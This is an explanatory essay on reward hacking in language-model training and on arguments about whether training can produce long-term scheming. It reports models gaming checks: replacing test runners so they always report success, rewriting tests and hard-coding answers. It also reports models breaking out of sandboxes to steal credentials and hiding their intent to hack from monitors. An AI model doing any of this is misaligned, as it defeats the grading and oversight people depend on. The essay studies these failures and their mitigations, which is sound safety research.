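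Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a wide range of hackable programming tasks, in an order chosen to encourage exploration. They gave the models no documents or hints, but both found hacks. In one environment, models could not overwrite many of the tests, and the researchers expected that a model would have to think hard about each problem to evade them. GPT-OSS instead learned to replace the program that ran the commands with one that always reported success. The researchers report no comparison with models trained without the easier tasks, so it isn't clear whether this hack depended on simpler ones.

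Learning to hack does not always lead to wider misconduct. Yudelson and Ivanov's models showed almost none, even on the evaluations that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a collection of techniques rather than a general disposition, because the models often tried one exploit in an unfamiliar environment and then gave up. They also suggest that reading about reward hacking beforehand may teach a model to treat it as a single trait of a malicious character.

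In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated security exercises, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It would also tamper with its own reward. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack. Qi and colleagues conclude tentatively that hacking during training may have contributed to real security incidents involving AI agents in 2026.

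These attacks involved long sequences of actions. The model already had the technical skills, and learning to hack led it to combine them for a score. It behaved well when there was no obvious grader.

### How much exposure a hack needs

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured how many examples of cheating a model has to see before reinforcement learning amplifies the cheating. Their task is based on Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle that Yuan and colleagues also used. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and can change either. Tampering is easy to identify because a separate check, hidden from training, determines whether the answer is right.

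Two of eight models learned to hack through reinforcement learning without being shown any examples of hacking. The researchers then trained models on 15,599 solutions that OpenAI's o4-mini had written, keeping every solution that passed the test, a common way to filter such data. About 1.2% of these had passed because o4-mini cheated. After this training the models still almost never hacked, but several started within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two reached hacking rates of 80% to 90%. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, still did not learn to hack.

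In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that contained cheating. The table gives the approximate hacking rate each model reached during reinforcement learning.

| Model | 5% cheating examples | 10% or 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 19% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 40% | 45–52% |

More cheating examples also made hacking start earlier, though their share of the data seems to matter more than their number. Llama 3.2's hacking rate stayed below 20% with nearly 200 cheating examples among 15,599, but reached 80% with 100 among 2,000.

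The examples also determined which hack a model learned. One model that had seen the examples rewrote the test so that it always passed, as o4-mini had done. Another model, which discovered hacking without them, worked out an expression and then changed the puzzle's target to match the result. That hack is only one edit away from an honest attempt, which may be why the model could find it unaided.

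Hacking then spread to other tasks. On a standard programming benchmark, the share of apparently successful solutions that relied on cheating rose from 3% to 38% for one model. These programs stored the expected answers instead of changing the test. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* likewise finds that exploits transfer in limited ways and pass from one model to another through examples. It also reports that, in several cases, exploits persisted longer in models that had learned them through reinforcement learning than in models that had copied them.

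Even a little exposure to a hack can be enough for training to make it common. Suppose each training step raises the odds of a hack (the ratio of attempts that hack to attempts that don't) by 10%. Hacking then reaches half of all attempts after about 48 steps if it starts at a rate of 1%, and after about 97 steps if it starts at 0.01%. Making the hack 100 times rarer at the start only doubles the time, provided that it appears at all.

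The growth rate can therefore matter more than the starting rate. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems and measured when hacks first made up at least half of the attempts. Some models that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach that point. Models could reach it sooner if they generated more attempts at each problem, presumably because a rare hack was then more likely to appear and earn a reward.

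Putting easy problems first also made hacking start earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard problems are then grouped late in training, when few honest attempts pass alongside the hacks. Group scoring makes this plausible. If one hack passes and the other 15 attempts fail, the hack scores 0.94. If 12 honest attempts also pass, each passing attempt, including the hack, scores only 0.19. Ordering problems in a way that helps a model learn a difficult skill can therefore also help it learn to cheat.

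Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that estimates how much hacking on one problem encourages hacking on others. One of the most influential examples was a program that stored the answers for a few inputs and returned 0 for everything else. Clear hacks like this were at first much rarer than ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the visible tests, but they eventually dominated. The researchers then used the simulator to reorder the same problems, which delayed the takeover by 97% on average.

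Another way to slow a hack is to penalise outputs that the starting model would rarely produce. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that hacking reached 49.8% without such a penalty, and that adding one suppressed it while preserving the gains in accuracy. The penalty works against hacks that are new to the model, but presumably less well against those it learned in earlier training.

### The case that training cannot build long-term deception

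All these exploits earn reward within a single task. A more dangerous model might behave well throughout training to gain power later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this scheming in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He put its probability at about 25% for a model somewhat above human level that pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation and was trained on long real-world tasks with the methods of the time.

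Scheming has several parts, which suggests an argument that training can't produce it:

1. Gradient descent changes a model only in directions where a very small change improves the current score.
2. A schemer needs an aim that extends beyond the current task, knowledge of how training works, and reasoning that connects good behaviour now with the aim later.
3. These parts earn nothing until all of them are present.
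4. There is therefore no slope towards scheming, and training will not build it.

The first premise is the best supported. Beren Millidge (2023), in *Gradient hacking extremely difficult*, uses it to argue against the related idea that part of a network could steer the network's training to protect itself. Millidge had tried to construct such a part by hand and failed. He argues that the part couldn't escape modification, because gradient descent adjusts every parameter at once, each in proportion to its effect on the loss. Each update also depends only on the current loss, so a part can't raise the loss now in exchange for lowering it later. A part also can't protect itself by making the loss jump if training alters it, because gradient descent responds only to the local slope.

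Suppose a harmful part produces a signal of strength a, which reaches the output through a connection of strength b and causes a loss of (ab)². The slope of the loss is 2ab² for the signal and 2a²b for the connection, so training weakens both at the same time. If both start at 1 and the step size is 0.1, one step reduces each to 0.8 and the loss from 1 to about 0.41.

But if a and b both start at 0.1, the same step reduces them by only 0.2%. Gradient descent barely weakens a part that has almost no effect, though it doesn't strengthen that part either. Millidge's argument therefore applies to parts that do harm during training. A schemer's aim need not do harm then, since the schemer behaves well during training.

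Millidge lists practical exceptions, such as limits on the size of updates and very flat regions where learning is slow. He also restricts the argument to training on a fixed supply of data. In reinforcement learning, a model's own attempts become its training data, so it might avoid learning something by never attempting it. But training works against partial versions of this strategy. If a model holds back in 15 of 16 attempts and succeeds in the other, training makes the success more common. Only a model that holds back every time avoids this, so the habit would have to be almost complete when it first appeared.

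According to Millidge, methods based on variation and selection are easier to exploit because they accept any improvement instead of taking the steepest one. Avida populations could also cross fitness valleys, but harmful intermediate steps have much less time to persist under gradient descent on a fixed supply of data.

### Parts that training rewards for other reasons

The third premise is much weaker. The parts of a complex feature can evolve because they are useful for something else, as Darwin argued, and several parts of scheming are useful in ordinary tasks.

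| Part | Why training might reward it | Evidence that it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of training and grading | It helps a model predict text and satisfy graders | Strong |
| Planning over many steps | Long tasks require it | Strong |
| Concealment | It protects a hack from detection | Moderate |
| An aim beyond the current task | Nothing in the task clearly requires it | Weak and conflicting |

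Qi and colleagues' model had the first two. It carried out long attacks, and its written reasoning was strongly aimed at satisfying the grader. Carlsmith had expected the knowledge to come early, because learning to predict human text already gives a model most of the relevant facts about AI training.

Concealment can also develop in small steps. Suppose a hack receives a reward of 1 if a monitor misses it and 0 otherwise. If the monitor catches 90% of hacks, the average reward is 0.1. A slightly better disguise that cuts the catch rate to 80% doubles the average reward. Each further improvement is also rewarded, as it was for the Avida organisms that hid their faster replication. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) saw something similar when they penalised a model for stating in its written reasoning that it intended to hack. According to Khalifa and colleagues, the model kept hacking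 but hid its intention.

In a section of his report, *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, Carlsmith examines how a model might develop an aim beyond the task. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, estimates the slope from a sample of the data.) Training might produce a long-term aim by accident because the aim goes along with good performance. For instance, a model might come to value power because power is useful in many tasks. But Carlsmith considers this one of the weaker parts of the usual story, since the usefulness of power within each task gives no reward for wanting it after the task ends.

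Developers could also train against such aims before a model has learned enough to hide them. Carlsmith warns that developers might not think of every dangerous aim or know when the model has learned enough to hide one, and that such an aim could still form later, as the model reflects on its goals.

The other possibility is that training creates the aim because scheming earns more reward. Suppose a model's aim is to get gold coins, but it also has a habit that lowers its reward. If its aim were to get coins over all time, it might behave perfectly in training so that it stayed free to collect more later. So many long-term aims would have this effect that one of them might be close to the model's existing aim. Carlsmith compares this to a neighbourhood with ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones, where the nearest restaurant is probably Chinese.

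The argument from small steps is strongest here. A model that wants coins for slightly longer than one task earns no extra reward unless it also reasons that behaving well now will protect its later coins. Without that reasoning, the longer aim may even distract it. Carlsmith calls this a relatively strong objection but does not consider it decisive, because a network with billions of parameters may offer gradual routes that nobody has imagined.

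Carlsmith adds that the honest alternatives are close too, because training has already pushed the model towards something near the intended goal. Correcting a slightly wrong idea of honesty may therefore be easier than building a long-term plan. This is especially likely if the model has a tangle of habits that all concern the current task, rather than a single, separate goal. Scheming also requires extra reasoning, which uses capacity that could have gone into the task. He still found the arguments for expecting scheming "fairly worrying".

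Later experiments support parts of both sides. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model expressed harmful aims and reasoned about hiding them, although neither behaviour had been rewarded. This counts against the step from the third premise to the conclusion, because training can evidently produce a trait without rewarding steps towards it, if the trait accompanies something that is rewarded. But a model can say or reason that it has a hidden aim without behaving well throughout training because of it. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation or of attempts to gain reward beyond the current task, even after extensive hacking. Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no misconduct outside tasks with a score to increase.

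Short-term deception therefore has many rewarded intermediate steps, and models have learned some of them. Nobody has shown a comparable series of steps for long-term deception. However, its main components can arise for other reasons, so its absence from these experiments is weaker evidence that it won't develop than it would be if every component had to evolve for scheming alone.

### Removing the rewards for small exploits

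Developers can remove some of the steps that lead to hacking. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before training, one model's hacking rate stayed near zero instead of reaching 96%, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly. This is unlikely to help with the two models that found hacks without any examples. Secure environments are a more general remedy, because a model can't learn from a hack that never works. In Jose and Stastny's study, models trained on a version of the tasks with the weaknesses fixed did not become misaligned in the way that models that learned to hack did.

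Repairing only some weaknesses may achieve little. In Avida, EQU still evolved under all 36 schemes that left one or two of the simpler functions unrewarded, because other routes remained. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* similarly raises the question of how far removing only the easy hacks suppresses hacking in general in language models. The answer probably depends on how much a model has already learned. If it can recall a difficult hack from its training data, or assemble one from ordinary programming skills, it doesn't need to learn the easy ones first. Developers cannot stop rewarding those skills, or the ability to work out what a grader rewards, without making the model much less useful.

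Penalties work well if detection is reliable. In the arithmetic puzzles, every hack changes a file, so comparing the files reveals it. Penalising these changes brought hacking below 20% while honest performance continued to improve. On harder tasks, no check catches every hack, and a penalty also favours the hacks that the monitor misses.

The same problem makes a fall in measured cheating hard to interpret. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Either successful prevention or better concealment could explain that result. Ofria's test also showed no improvement in the organisms that had learned to stop copying themselves during the test.
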